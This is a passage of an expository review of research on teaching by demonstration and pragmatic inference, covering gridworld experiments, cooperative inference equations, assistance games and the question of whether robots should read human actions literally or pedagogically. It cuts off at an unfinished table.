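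The last formula comes from earlier research on teaching concepts by example. A teacher who illustrated "even numbers" by drawing three examples at random from a fixed set, with repeats allowed, would be as likely to draw (2, 2, 2) as (2, 18, 202). But a learner who saw (2, 2, 2) would probably think the concept was "the number 2", so a helpful teacher chooses (2, 18, 202).

The paper's appendix applies the model to a grid three squares wide and two tall. Suppose the demonstrator starts in the middle of the bottom row and wants to reach X, in the top left corner. The other possible goal, Y, is in the top right corner. The outer path to X goes left and then up, while the inner path goes up and then left. They are equally short, but going up first is also a sensible way to start towards Y. In this table, the probabilities for doing the task are invented, and the rest are calculated from the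 formulas.

| Path | Doing, if the goal is X | Doing, if the goal is Y | Observer's belief in X | Showing X, α = 1 | Showing X, α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer path to X | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 49% | 71% |
| Inner path to X | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.82 | 41% | 29% |
| Inner path to Y | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 9% | under 0.1% |
| Outer path to Y | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 1% | under 0.1% |

The observer isn't certain that the goal is X after either of the top two paths, even though both end there, because the observer allows for mistakes. Someone who wanted Y is more likely to end up at X by mistake after going up than after going left.

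With α at 5, the demonstrator takes the outer path 71% of the time. With α at 1, showing is almost the same as doing, and the demonstrator ends at the wrong goal about one time in ten, which nobody trying to teach the way to X would do. The formula allows this because it scores a path only by what the observer will believe afterwards and ignores the path's own rewards and penalties. Raising α makes wrong endings rare in this example, but it would also make the demonstrator accept a very long detour for a tiny gain in clarity. Ho and colleagues limited detours by considering only paths that were below a maximum length and had at least a minimum probability of occurring in ordinary doing.

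### Which way people approach a goal

Their first experiment used a larger grid with three possible goals and 59 participants, who first found the reward by exploring. The researchers then told everyone where the reward was in each round. They paid one group for reaching it and the other according to how well a partner did after seeing their moves.

Two of the goals had a revealing side to enter from, because the route to the other side looked for longer like a trip to a different goal. People who were showing entered from the revealing side 1.82 times out of 3 on average, compared with 1.05 for people who were only doing the task. (The published sequence of rounds includes one of these goals only twice, which may be why its average was lower, but both groups played the same sequence.)

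The model predicted no difference for the third goal, but people who were showing the task swerved on the way to it in an average of 0.83 rounds, against 0.26 for people who were just doing it. Ho and colleagues suggest that the swerving was meant to signal a direct approach, presumably because a zigzag is the closest a grid allows to a diagonal line. They noticed the pattern by looking at the paths, so it needs a new test.

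The partner was going to see where each path ended, so people hardly needed to choose a revealing approach. They may have wanted the partner to understand early, which is what Dragan and Srinivasa's legible robot is designed to achieve, or they may have worried that the partner would attribute the ending to carelessness. The experiment can't distinguish between these motives.

### The coloured tiles

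In the second experiment, an observer could not learn what was being taught just from where the path ended. Participants moved a marker across a grid to a yellow goal square. White squares were always safe. Each of the three other colours (orange, purple and cyan) was either safe or lost the participant two points per step, so there were eight possible reward functions.

All the participants first practised with each of the eight combinations of safe and unsafe colours. They found out by trial and error which colours lost points, then applied this to a new grid without feedback. The researchers then told them which colours were safe in each round and split them into two groups of 29. Both groups earned points for their own moves. The showing group also knew that another person would watch their moves, without seeing the points, and would then have to cross a different grid. The grids had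 to differ because, if the learner had faced the same one, the best lesson would have been an efficient path to copy.

People who were only doing the task took efficient routes. If purple and cyan were both safe but the shortest route crossed only purple, an observer would learn nothing about cyan. People who were showing the task visited a wider variety of safe colours. Once they had reached a coloured tile, they also spent more of their remaining moves on coloured tiles (87% against 82%), although white squares were just as safe. The largest difference was that people who were showing retraced their steps more, revisiting squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for those only doing the task. They often went back and forth where two safe colours met.

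These movements could have been restlessness, so Ho and colleagues fitted both models to the data, giving the ordinary planner whatever level of noise fitted best. The showing model still fitted the showing group better, and the ordinary planner fitted the doing group better. The two groups earned about the same number of points, since extra steps on safe squares lost none. The experiment therefore shows how people teach when being clear takes only a little extra time, but it didn't test how much they would give up to be clear.

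Ho and colleagues then gave the paths to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which adjusts a weight for each colour until the observed paths are as probable as possible for someone only doing the task. The algorithm had no information that anyone was teaching, yet its weights came closer to the true ones when it learned from the showing group. So a keyhole observer can benefit from a pedagogical demonstration without recognising it as one. Ho and colleagues later showed the same demonstrations to new participants to test whether an observer who did recognise the teaching would learn still more.

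### Paying for clarity

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, replaced the 2016 formula with one that includes the cost of acting. At each step the demonstrator earns:

showing reward = task reward + κ × (observer's belief in the truth after the step − belief before it)

κ measures how much the demonstrator cares about being understood. When κ is zero, the demonstrator is only doing the task, and a negative κ would describe someone trying to hide the truth.

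This fixes the small-grid example. Suppose that reaching X earns five points, reaching Y earns nothing and κ is 5. The outer path raises the observer's belief in X from 0.50 to 0.98, so it is worth 5 + 5 × 0.48, or 7.4 points. The inner path is worth 6.6. The two paths to Y earn no task points and lower the observer's belief in X, so they are worth −1.6 and −2.4. A demonstrator who chose among the four paths by noisy rationality, with a temperature of one, would take the outer path 69% of the time and end at Y about once in 8,000 attempts. If the outer path required extra effort that subtracted one point from its value, the demonstrator would take it only 46% of the time. Doubling κ would raise that to 65%.

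The formula also explains why a demonstrator might cross the same colour twice. Suppose the demonstrator can continue equally well over a white square or a cyan one. At a temperature of one, someone only doing the task would step on cyan half the time if it was safe, but only 12% of the time if it lost them two points. An initially undecided observer would therefore be 81% sure that cyan was safe after one such step, 95% sure after two and 99% sure after three. With κ at 5, those steps are worth about 1.5, 0.7 and 0.2 points to the demonstrator. If the effort of each crossing took away half a point, the demonstrator would cross twice and stop. Persiani and Hellström's planner, by contrast, could keep raising its score by looping.

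Danger is harder to show than safety. If the demonstrator avoids cyan once, the observer is only 64% sure that it is dangerous, because people often choose the white square even when cyan is safe.

The 2018 model plans one step at a time, so it doesn't need a list of possible paths. It can describe long, repetitive demonstrations and tasks in which actions have uncertain results. When Ho and colleagues applied it to the coloured-tile data, planning for the observer's beliefs significantly improved the fit for seven of the eight reward functions in the showing group, but for only one in the doing group.

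The model still assumes that the demonstrator knows exactly how each step will change the observer's beliefs. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is rarely true, and that the learner can't act or respond. A mother who sees her infant do something irrelevant with the cups can change her next demonstration, but this demonstrator never gets to look. (Assistance games, in which a human and a machine share a reward that only the human knows, let both sides act.)

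### Taking a risk to make a point

Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2021), in *Communication in Action*, tested whether demonstrators count on observers to read their intentions or only to notice what happens. They gave 80 people a grid with green "jumper" tiles. Someone stepping off a strong jumper moved two squares three times out of four and otherwise moved one. With a weak jumper, the odds were reversed. Participants lost ten points for each red square and one for each step, and gained fifty for reaching the goal. All participants knew whether the jumpers in a given round were strong or weak. Those in the showing group also gained or lost fifty points depending on whether a partner could tell which they were.

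A demonstrator can let the partner see how jumpers work by using them repeatedly where it is safe. The more interesting option is to try to jump over a red square, which loses an average of 2.5 points with a strong jumper and 7.5 with a weak one, so only someone who believes the jumper is strong has much reason to try.

Suppose that walking around the red square loses five points, and that the demonstrator tries to jump it but lands on it. A partner who only counted results would see the failure as a sign of weakness and be 25% sure that the demonstrator was a strong jumper. A partner who also considered why anyone would attempt the jump, modeling the demonstrator as noisily rational with a temperature of one, would be 80% sure. So the failed jump is a good lesson only for a partner who thinks about what the demonstrator was trying to do.

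People showing the task made about 0.7 more jumps per round than people only doing it, and the odds that a given jump was risky were more than twice as high. Ho and colleagues compared the people who were showing with two simulated demonstrators. Both simulations jumped more than an ordinary planner, but only the one designed to plan for an observer who reasons about intentions took more risks. This is stronger evidence than the coloured-tile results that people plan for an observer who is trying to understand them, because here showing could leave the demonstrator worse off.

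Adding planning for an observer's beliefs to the model also significantly improved its fit to the doing group, though by much less than for the showing group. This result is harder to explain, because the doing group had no observer. The added parameters may have captured something besides teaching, such as curiosity about the jumpers.

### When observers know that a demonstration is meant for them

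In all these models, the demonstrator plans for a literal observer. A pragmatic observer accounts for this planning and asks which reward function would have led a teacher to choose the observed path. On the small grid, an observer who assumed the demonstrator was showing, with α at 5, would be over 99.9% sure of X after seeing either path to it.

To see whether people reason this way, Ho and colleagues showed all 464 coloured-tile demonstrations to new observers, each of whom saw one. They told half the observers that their partner knew about them and was trying to show which colours were safe, and told the other half nothing about this. Each observer then judged whether each colour was safe and rated their confidence. Because the researchers varied the instructions separately from the demonstrations, some observers believed an ordinary performance was a lesson, and others saw a lesson without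 knowing it was one.

| | Odds of a correct judgement | Confidence (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator was showing, not just doing | 1.5 times higher | 3.3 points higher |
| Observer believed the demonstrator was showing | 1.14 times higher | 3.6 points higher |

An observer who would otherwise be right 75% of the time would be right about 82% of the time with a demonstration made for teaching, and about 77% of the time after being told that the demonstrator was teaching. The demonstrator's actions affected accuracy much more than the observer's interpretation of them did. Being told this raised confidence as much as the better demonstrations did, though, so observers who believed they were being taught became more confident with little gain in accuracy.

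Ho and colleagues found no significant evidence that the benefit of the instructions depended on whether they were true. This doesn't show that it is safe to read lessons into ordinary behaviour, because the benefit was so small, and the estimate of how it varied so uncertain, that all of it could have come from demonstrations that really were lessons.

In the jumper task, the 320 observers judged the jumpers significantly more accurately after watching people who had been showing the task rather than just doing it, but telling observers about the demonstrator's intention had no detectable effect. The simulations had led the researchers to expect no effect. There were only two possible answers, and the demonstrations left little room for interpretation to help.

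Ho and colleagues also simulated an observer who wasn't sure whether a person was showing the task or just doing it. In both tasks, this observer learned more from people who were showing, and was more likely to conclude that they were trying to be informative. The demonstrations must therefore contain some evidence of the intention behind them.

### Why being addressed may matter more to children

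The 2021 paper also applies the model to three earlier experiments in which infants or young children learned different things from similar actions depending on whether the adult addressed them.

In an experiment by Butler and Markman, an adult who was tidying a table put an unfamiliar block on some paperclips, which stuck to it. The adult either appeared to drop the block ("Oops!"), placed it there deliberately without engaging the child, or said "Look, watch this" first. The children then played with similar blocks that weren't magnetic. Four-year-olds tried hardest to pick up paperclips when the adult had addressed the child, and their effort didn't detectably differ between the other two conditions. Three-year-olds didn't show this pattern.

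Ho and colleagues explain the result with two effects. First, a literal observer knows that the adult is tidying, and putting the block on the paperclips doesn't help with that, so the placement looks like noise. A pragmatic observer can explain it as an attempt to inform. Second, the pragmatic observer draws a stronger conclusion from the paperclips sticking, because the adult apparently wanted the child to see it.

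Hernik and Csibra showed infants videos in which an upturned flower pot seemed to peel a banana. Infants whom the demonstrator had addressed kept looking longer at later scenes in which the same pot left a banana unpeeled. Infants who had not been addressed did so only in the first set of test scenes. When the pot had changed nothing, addressing the infants made no detectable difference. This fits the model, because the infants then had no evidence of a function for the address to strengthen.

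Being addressed can also make an observer less likely to copy an action. Király and colleagues had an adult switch on a light by touching it with their head. When the adult first looked at the infants and called their names, the infants were more likely to copy the head movement if the adult's hands were free than if the adult was holding a blanket. Without these cues, the researchers found no difference. In the model, a teacher with free hands chose the head over an easier method, so using the head must matter. A teacher with full hands had no other way to switch on the light, so the infant learns only that the light is worth switching on, and can use their own hands if they are free.

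Ho and colleagues were explaining results they already knew. They decided which conditions called for a literal observer and which for a pragmatic one, and they adjusted the models' settings, although the main patterns in the paperclip model held across a range of settings. A simpler explanation for the paperclip result is that "Look, watch this" makes a child pay attention. That explanation fits the light result less well, because even when the adult didn't address the infant, the adult waited until the infant was watching. Attention alone also wouldn't explain why it mattered whether the adult's hands were free.

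## How an observer should read an action chosen to inform it

A learner who finds out that 4 belongs to a set of numbers can't tell whether the rule is "multiples of four" or "even numbers", because 4 fits both. If a helpful teacher chose the example, the learner can infer more. A teacher with "even numbers" in mind could have ruled out "multiples of four" by choosing 6, so the choice of 4 suggests "multiples of four". The teacher may also have expected the learner to reason this way, and the learner may know that. Ho and colleagues' demonstrators planned for a literal observer, so the reasoning stopped after one step. With a pragmatic observer it can continue, because each side's best choice depends on the other's.

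### Two equations that need each other

Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, write the problem as a pair of equations:

P_teacher(data | concept) ∝ P_learner(concept | data)^α

P_learner(concept | data) ∝ P_teacher(data | concept) × P(concept)

The first has the same form as Ho and colleagues' 2016 formula for showing a task, with examples in place of paths. The second is Bayes' rule, except that the learner assumes the examples were chosen by a teacher rather than produced by chance.

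Each equation depends on the solution to the other. One way to solve them is to start with a guess about how the teacher picks examples, work out what the learner would conclude, then what a teacher would show that learner, and repeat until the answers stop changing. Shafto and colleagues claim only that the end point describes how people teach and learn, not that people go through these rounds in their heads. The equations usually have several solutions, so the starting guess matters. Shafto and colleagues start with a teacher who picks examples at random, and set α to one.

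*Optimal Cooperative Inference* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2017) studies almost the same pair of equations, with α set to one and an extra term for the teacher's prior preference for each example. One of its cases has the same structure as the number puzzle. Suppose the teacher can show either 4 or 6, and the learner starts by ruling out only the rules that the example contradicts.

| Round | Learner's belief in "multiples of four" after seeing 4 | Chance that a teacher of "even numbers" shows 4 | Chance that the learner gets the rule right |
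|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 33% | 67% |
| 2 | 75% | 20% | 80% |
| 3 | 83% | 14% | 86% |
| 10 | 95% | 5% | 95% |
| Limit | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Most of the gain comes in the first few rounds, so people who thought only two or three steps ahead would still do well.

Yang and colleagues prove when this works, assuming that there are as many possible sets of examples as concepts and that all are equally likely beforehand. The rounds converge if each set of examples can be paired with a different concept that it fits, and they lead to perfect communication exactly when there is only one such pairing. Here the only pairing is 4 with "multiples of four" and 6 with "even numbers". If the teacher could show only 4 or 8, either number could go with either rule, and the learner would stay at 50% however long both sides reasoned, unless they had already agreed on a code.

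Perfect communication also requires some combinations of rule and example to be impossible. Suppose the learner allows for slips, and starts out thinking that a teacher of "multiples of four" shows 6 one hundredth as often as 4. The learner's chance of getting the rule right then levels off at about 83%. Yang and colleagues find something similar when the learner has to tell a straight line from a curve using data points. Communication could be perfect at every signal strength they tried only if the learner assumed that errors never exceed some fixed size. In inverse planning, an observer who assumes that the actor is noisily rational can never be quite certain of the goal, because such an actor might do anything.

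The learner's reasoning helps most when the teacher has poor examples to choose from. In another of Yang and colleagues' cases, numbers pass a test if they reach a cutoff, which is 1, 2 or 3. The teacher may say only that 0 fails and that one other number passes. A literal learner who hears that 2 passes can't tell whether the cutoff is 1 or 2. Even if the teacher always picks the best example, this learner is right only 61% of the time on average. A pragmatic learner reasons that a teacher with a cutoff of 1 would have said that 1 passes, so the cutoff must be 2. Similarly, if the teacher says that 3 passes, the learner infers that the cutoff is 3. By Yang and colleagues' theorem, this learner ends up always right.

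Later papers relax some of the assumptions. *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* (2019) shows that alternating between the two equations also solves them when some concepts or examples are more likely than others at the outset. In *Sequential Cooperative Bayesian Inference* (2020), the teacher gives examples over several rounds and the learner updates after each one, so the teacher can choose the next example to suit the learner's current beliefs.

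### The rectangle game

Shafto and colleagues tested their model on 73 students. In the main version of the game, a teacher sees a rectangle on a board and marks two points to help a learner guess where it is. The computer labels each point as inside or outside. In the model, the teacher puts two inside points in opposite corners, because the learner draws the tightest rectangle around them. The teacher puts outside points just beyond the edge.

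The 18 students who taught did much the same. Adjusted for area, 87% of the points they put inside the rectangle were in the corners, compared with the 50% expected from random clicking. Of the points they put outside, 97% were in the band nearest the edge, again adjusted for area.

These choices show that people pick helpful examples, but not that they expect a pragmatic learner. Opposite corners are also the best choice for a literal learner, since fewer rectangles contain both points. The learners' guesses are more informative about the second equation. When students believed that a teacher had chosen two inside points, they tended to draw rectangles with those points in the corners. A learner who thought the points had landed at random would have no reason to put them there. Shafto and colleagues also report good fits in two more experiments, one on concepts defined by a typical example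 and one on cause and effect.

People's examples can have more structure than these games allow. *Pedagogical learning* (2017) studied people teaching regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text, by giving strings that do or don't match. The helpful examples came in clusters, so each depended on the others and their order mattered. Many learning algorithms would miss this structure because they assume that examples arrive independently.

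### When teaching is only a means

The teacher in these equations wants the learner to know something, whereas a person with a kitchen robot mostly wants dinner. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes the second situation as a game, now usually called an assistance game. A human and a robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows the reward function. The robot starts with a prior over the possible functions. At each step, both see the state of the world and act, and each sees what the other did. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that earns the most reward on average.

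Because the robot tries to maximize the human's reward, a robot that watches someone make coffee learns to make coffee for that person rather than to want coffee itself. Neither of them is rewarded for teaching or learning as such, so the human teaches only when a better-informed robot will later be useful enough to justify the effort.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that in some assistance games, the human can do better than by acting as would be optimal alone, even when the robot uses ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes the human acts that way. In their example, the human makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ. At first, the robot treats every θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

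Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. Someone acting alone would make two staples. The robot would conclude that θ is somewhere below one half, act on the average of 0.25, and make 90 staples.

| The human makes | Value of the human's items | The robot makes | Value of the robot's items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

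The human gives up 0.02 and gains 4.10 from the robot's work. The same trade is worthwhile whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 and 0.55). At the lower end, two staples and 90 more are worth 92 × (1 − θ), which is exactly 51, so the two options are equal.

The theorem shows that acting as if alone can be a mistake, but not that the mistake usually matters much. Only 11% of the possible preferences fall in that range, and averaged over all possible preferences, teaching raises the total from 69 to just under 69.3. The robot also doesn't need to be pragmatic. A literal robot that sees one of each concludes that θ is exactly one half, which is wrong when θ is 0.49 but still leads it to make the right supplies.

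Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also ran a simulation in which the benefit was more consistent. A simulated human steered a robot around a grid where some areas were worth more than others, and the robot then navigated on its own from a random position. The expert demonstrator went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest. The instructive demonstrator also tried to match the mixture of places that the robot would predict for someone with that reward function, and so visited both good areas in the paper's illustration. Over 500 randomly chosen reward functions, with either three or ten features to learn, the robot lost significantly less reward after instructive demonstrations. This robot was also literal, and it did best when it assumed a moderate amount of noise in the human's behaviour. If it assumed random behaviour, it learned nothing. If it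 assumed perfect behaviour, many reward functions predicted the same path, so the demonstration could not show which one was correct.

### A cook who waits

Finding the best pair of policies treats the two players as if someone could program both before the human learns what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that this is infeasible with real people. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, replace the perfectly coordinated human with a noisily rational one who takes the robot's beliefs into account:

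P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × Q)

robot's new belief in a goal ∝ P(action | goal) × robot's old belief in it

Q is the reward the human and robot can expect from now on if the human takes this action, given what the robot currently believes, and a higher β means the human's choices are less noisy. The robot then picks the action with the highest Q on average over the goals it still considers possible. Q depends on how the robot will interpret the action, and the interpretation depends on Q, so this is another pair of equations that must be solved together. Fisac and colleagues solve them backwards from the last step of the task. Unlike Ho and colleagues' 2018 demonstrator, this human needs no separate reward for being understood, because a robot that understands her is more likely to cook the right meal.

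In one example, the human wants soup but the robot believes she wants salad. On the second turn she waits. A literal robot, which assumes she acts as if it already knew the recipe, does not infer that she wants soup. A pragmatic robot does, because someone who wanted salad would have added spinach to confirm the robot's belief. The human acts the same way in both cases, so all of the benefit comes from the robot's interpretation.

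An experiment with four possible recipes compared two human-robot pairs. In one, the human acted as if alone and the robot used ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. In the other, the human acted to teach the robot, and the robot expected to be taught.

| How rational the human is | Right recipe, acting as if alone | Right recipe, teaching |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
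| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

At β = 1 the human is so erratic that neither pair does much better than guessing. At higher values of β, the teaching pair does far better than the other pair. However, the comparison changes the human and the robot together, so it can't show which change is responsible for the difference.

### Making the calculation cheaper

To find the best pair of policies, a standard planner has to consider every rule the human might follow, such as "tomatoes for soup, bread for a sandwich". With four recipes and four possible human actions, there are 4⁴ = 256 such rules. Pairing each rule with each of four robot actions gives 1,024 options at every step, and the number grows exponentially with the number of recipes.

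*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) shows how to avoid most of this work. Because the human knows what she wants, the planner can calculate what she would do for each recipe once it has settled how the robot would respond to each of her actions. It can then ignore the other rules and choose only between the robot's four actions. Malik and colleagues prove that this shortcut still finds the optimal policy. It also works with humans who don't always choose the best action, as long as their choices depend on how much each action is worth to the pair.

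With two ingredients and three recipes, the standard method took 395 seconds and the new method took 0.11. The standard method ran out of memory at four recipes, while the new one solved six in about a third of a second. Both methods took longer with more ingredients. With three, the new method took five seconds, and the standard one hadn't finished after two hours.

Some of the solutions look odd. In one task, a sandwich needs two units of bread and one of meat, and soup needs one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes. The robot starts with meat. A human who wants soup then prepares tomatoes, and one who wants a sandwich does nothing. Waiting would be pointless if she were working alone, but preparing bread would be ambiguous because both recipes use it. The robot can infer from her waiting that she wants a sandwich, since it knows she would have started on the tomatoes if she had wanted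 soup. In a comparison, pairs that solved the game this way always made the right recipe, while pairs using ordinary inverse reinforcement learning failed up to half the time.

Malik and colleagues then varied the human's behaviour and the robot's assumptions separately, in a task with three ingredients and four recipes. Averaged over four versions of the robot, the pair made the right recipe 94% of the time when a rational human taught and 91% when a noisy human did. When the human acted as if alone, the averages fell to 70% for the rational human and 41% for the noisy one. Changing the robot's assumptions mattered much less, with average success ranging from 66% to 77% across the four versions. A robot that assumed a rational human acting alone still succeeded every time with a rational human who was teaching. So in this task, most of the advantage over ordinary inverse reinforcement learning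 came from the human's behaviour. Fisac and colleagues' soup example shows that the robot's interpretation can also determine the outcome, but it is a single case chosen to illustrate the point.

It therefore matters whether real people teach. Malik and colleagues ran a pilot study in which 12 people cooked with two virtual robots, after learning that one was a "student" that expected teaching and the other an "observer" that didn't. Across all tasks, the student robot's advantage was not significant (p = 0.08). It was significant in the task with five recipes, but each person did that task only once with each robot. Ten of the 12 preferred the student, though the labels may have influenced them. Many said they had behaved similarly with both. One participant said she chose ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as quickly as possible with either robot.

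### Robots that practise being understood

Even with the shortcut, these planners work only on small problems. In *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022) got some of the same benefits without solving a game. They trained two simulated robot arms, a teacher and a learner, to arrange three blocks in 35 different ways.

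Suppose a green block and a red block are close together, a blue one is farther away, and the teacher wants blue next to green. If the teacher moves blue to green, blue also ends up near red, so the learner can't tell whether the goal was to put blue next to green or next to red. If the teacher moves green to blue instead, the goal is clear.

A naive teacher is trained only to reach each goal, while a pedagogical teacher also receives an extra reward whenever it can infer its goal from its own movements. This reward makes it favour movements that suit one goal and not another. In 500 situations with two easily confused goals, the naive teacher's demonstrations were ambiguous 64% of the time, compared with 9% for the pedagogical teacher's.

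In work by Caselles-Dupré and colleagues, a learner interprets a demonstration by inferring which goal would have made the learner itself act that way. The teacher tells it whether the guess was right, and the learner also practises on its own. The researchers call the learner "pragmatic" if it gets an extra reward for recognising its own goals from its actions. The term usually describes a learner that assumes the teacher is trying to inform it, but this learner makes no assumption about that. The extra reward makes its behaviour differ more from goal to goal, which helps it interpret someone else's.

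| Teacher and learner | Goals inferred, 100 demonstrations per goal | Goals reached, 100 per goal | Combined score, 100 per goal | Combined score, 1,000 per goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, literal | 31% | 50% | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Naive, pragmatic | 61% | 85% | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| Pedagogical, literal | 50% | 63% | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| Pedagogical, pragmatic | 69% | 89% | 0.62 | 0.82 |

The combined score is the share of goals inferred multiplied by the share reached. With few demonstrations, changing the learner helped more than changing the teacher. With ten times as many, changing the teacher helped slightly more, and all the differences were smaller. The learner's method suits this experiment well because both arms have the same body, the same possible actions and similar training, so what the learner would have done is a good guide to what the teacher meant. It would be a worse guide to what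 a human teacher meant.

### Trusting the teacher to teach

The pragmatic observers in the other models also depend on the actor choosing actions in the way they assume, and a person who is trying to teach may still choose differently. Fisac and colleagues imagine a human who presses a red or a blue button to ask for a red or a blue object. If she expects the robot to fetch the object of the other colour, she will press blue when she wants red, and a robot that expects this will bring the right one. People tend to settle on the obvious convention, in which each button requests the object of its own colour, but the reversed convention also solves the equations, and they don't favour either.

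The observer may also be wrong to assume there is a teacher. In the rectangle game, the students who thought a teacher had chosen their examples drew rectangles around points that the researchers had generated from a set of fixed patterns. Their mistake did no harm because there was no true rectangle to find. In Fisac and colleagues' kitchen, a cook who wants salad might pause to answer the phone. The pragmatic robot would interpret the pause as a request for soup and purée the tomatoes.

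## What happens when the observer assumes the wrong kind of actor

The robot that purées tomatoes because the cook answered the phone has mistaken a cook who is just working for one who is trying to teach it. Researchers call this human-model misspecification, meaning that people don't choose their actions the way the observer assumes. A robot makes the opposite error when it reads a cook literally while the cook is trying to teach it. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) compares the two errors and argues that a robot that can't tell which kind of person it is facing may be safer reading people literally.

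### The grass and the pavement

In one example, a robot watches someone walk to a destination and has to work out whether walking on the grass is allowed. It already knows the pavement is allowed. If the grass is allowed too, the two routes are equally good, so a person who is only walking takes each half the time. A person who wants to teach the robot always takes the grass, because that shows it is allowed. If the grass is forbidden, both people take the pavement.

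Seeing someone on the grass settles the question for either observer. Suppose instead that the person takes the pavement, and that the observer had thought "allowed" and "forbidden" equally likely. For a literal observer, the pavement is half as probable if the grass is allowed, which leaves a 1/3 chance that it is. A pragmatic observer reasons that a teacher would have used the grass, so the chance is zero. If a share m of people teach, someone who is allowed on the grass takes the pavement with probability (1 − m)/2, and the right answer is:

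P(grass allowed | pavement) = (1 − m) / (3 − m)

This gives 1/3 if nobody teaches, 1/5 if half of people do, and zero if everyone does.

All these values are below one half, so both observers' best guess is that the grass is forbidden. With an ordinary walker, the pragmatic observer's mistake is to be certain of it. Suppose that asking takes a minute and that permission to use the grass would save six. The literal observer expects asking to save two minutes, which is more than the minute it takes, so it asks, while the pragmatic observer expects to save nothing and doesn't ask. The pragmatic observer also has trouble correcting its mistake. If the same person crosses the grass the next day, the literal observer learns that the grass is allowed. The pragmatic observer has already ruled that out, and its model also gives zero probability to anyone crossing forbidden grass, so applying Bayes'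 rule means dividing zero by zero.

A score that penalises false certainty distinguishes the four combinations of person and observer. In this table, the penalty is the squared difference between the probability the observer assigns to the grass being allowed and the truth, which is 1 if it is allowed and 0 if it is not.

| Person | Observer | Belief in "allowed" after seeing pavement | Average penalty |
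|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching | Pragmatic | 0 | 0 |
| Teaching | Literal | 1/3 | 0.056 |
| Only walking | Literal | 1/3 | 0.167 |
| Only walking | Pragmatic | 0 | 0.250 |

### A proof in three lines

When a person and a robot share a payoff, U, the person may only do the task (H0) or may also teach (H1). The literal robot, R0, responds as well as possible to H0, and the pragmatic robot, R1, responds as well as possible to H1. Milli and Dragan prove that if H1 does at least as well with R0 as H0 does, then U(H1, R1) ≥ U(H1, R0) ≥ U(H0, R0) ≥ U(H0, R1).

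1. U(H1, R1) ≥ U(H1, R0), because R1 is the best response to H1.
2. U(H1, R0) ≥ U(H0, R0), because H1 does at least as well with R0 as H0 does.
3. U(H0, R0) ≥ U(H0, R1), because R0 is the best response to H0.

A literal robot with a teacher therefore never does worse than a pragmatic robot with someone who isn't teaching. The proof makes only a weak assumption about the teacher, that the lessons are at least as useful as ordinary behaviour. Its assumption about the robots is stronger. The literal robot, R0, has to be the best possible response to how people really do the task, and the pragmatic robot, R1, to how they really teach.

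This ranking is a limited guide to choosing a robot. The two mismatches involve different people, and the literal robot comes out ahead partly because its person is helping it. A designer can choose the robot but usually can't choose the person, and for any given person, the ranking favours the robot with the right model of that person. The literal robot does have the better worst case, since U(H0, R0) is at least as high as U(H0, R1), which is a good reason to prefer it if the designer knows nothing about the users.

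To keep the average penalty low, a designer needs to know what share of people teach and how much each mistake adds to the penalty. In the grass example, reading a teacher literally adds 0.056, and reading an ordinary walker as a teacher adds 0.083. The pragmatic observer therefore does better on average if more than 60% of people teach.

### When people tried to teach

Milli and Dragan tested the ranking on demonstrations from Ho and colleagues' coloured-tile experiment, which recruited 60 people. Each simulated robot watched a demonstration and picked the most probable of the eight reward functions. The models of doing and showing used the settings that Ho and colleagues found matched people best.

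As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with people who were only doing the task than the literal robot did with people who were showing it. But the literal robot did slightly better than the pragmatic one with people who were showing the task. That difference wasn't significant, so it doesn't establish that literal reading is better with teachers, but it does suggest that the pragmatic robot lost its expected advantage. The pragmatic robot was more accurate when Milli and Dragan generated demonstrations from the teaching model itself, so it must have lost that advantage because real teachers differ from the model.

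This may be because some of the people asked to teach were just doing the task. The model of doing was the better fit for 89.7% of the people asked only to do the task, but the model of teaching was the better fit for only 70.0% of those asked to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which 70% of people taught and the rest only did the task, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to about 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

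They also simulated people who sometimes chose a move to teach and sometimes just to get on with the task. An even mix of the two best fitted the group as a whole, and with people like that the pragmatic robot was still 97% accurate. But individuals varied a lot, with some close to pure teaching and others close to pure doing. When the simulation included these differences, accuracy fell to 90% again.

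This explains only part of the result, because the pragmatic robot would have beaten the literal one even at 90%. Milli and Dragan conclude that real teachers also depart from the model in ways nobody has identified, and that these departures hurt the pragmatic robot more. They consider this a stronger reason for literal reading than the risk that some people aren't teaching.

### Predicting people better and understanding them worse

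Milli and Dragan tried to improve the pragmatic robot by giving it a more accurate model of people, the half-and-half mixture. The mixture predicted the showing group's moves far better than either pure model, but the robot's guesses about the reward were no more accurate.

They use a small example to show how this can happen. Suppose that people want either A or B and can go left, down the middle or right. Of three people who want A, two go left and one takes the middle. Of six who want B, two take the middle and four go right. Here are two models of their behaviour:

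| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
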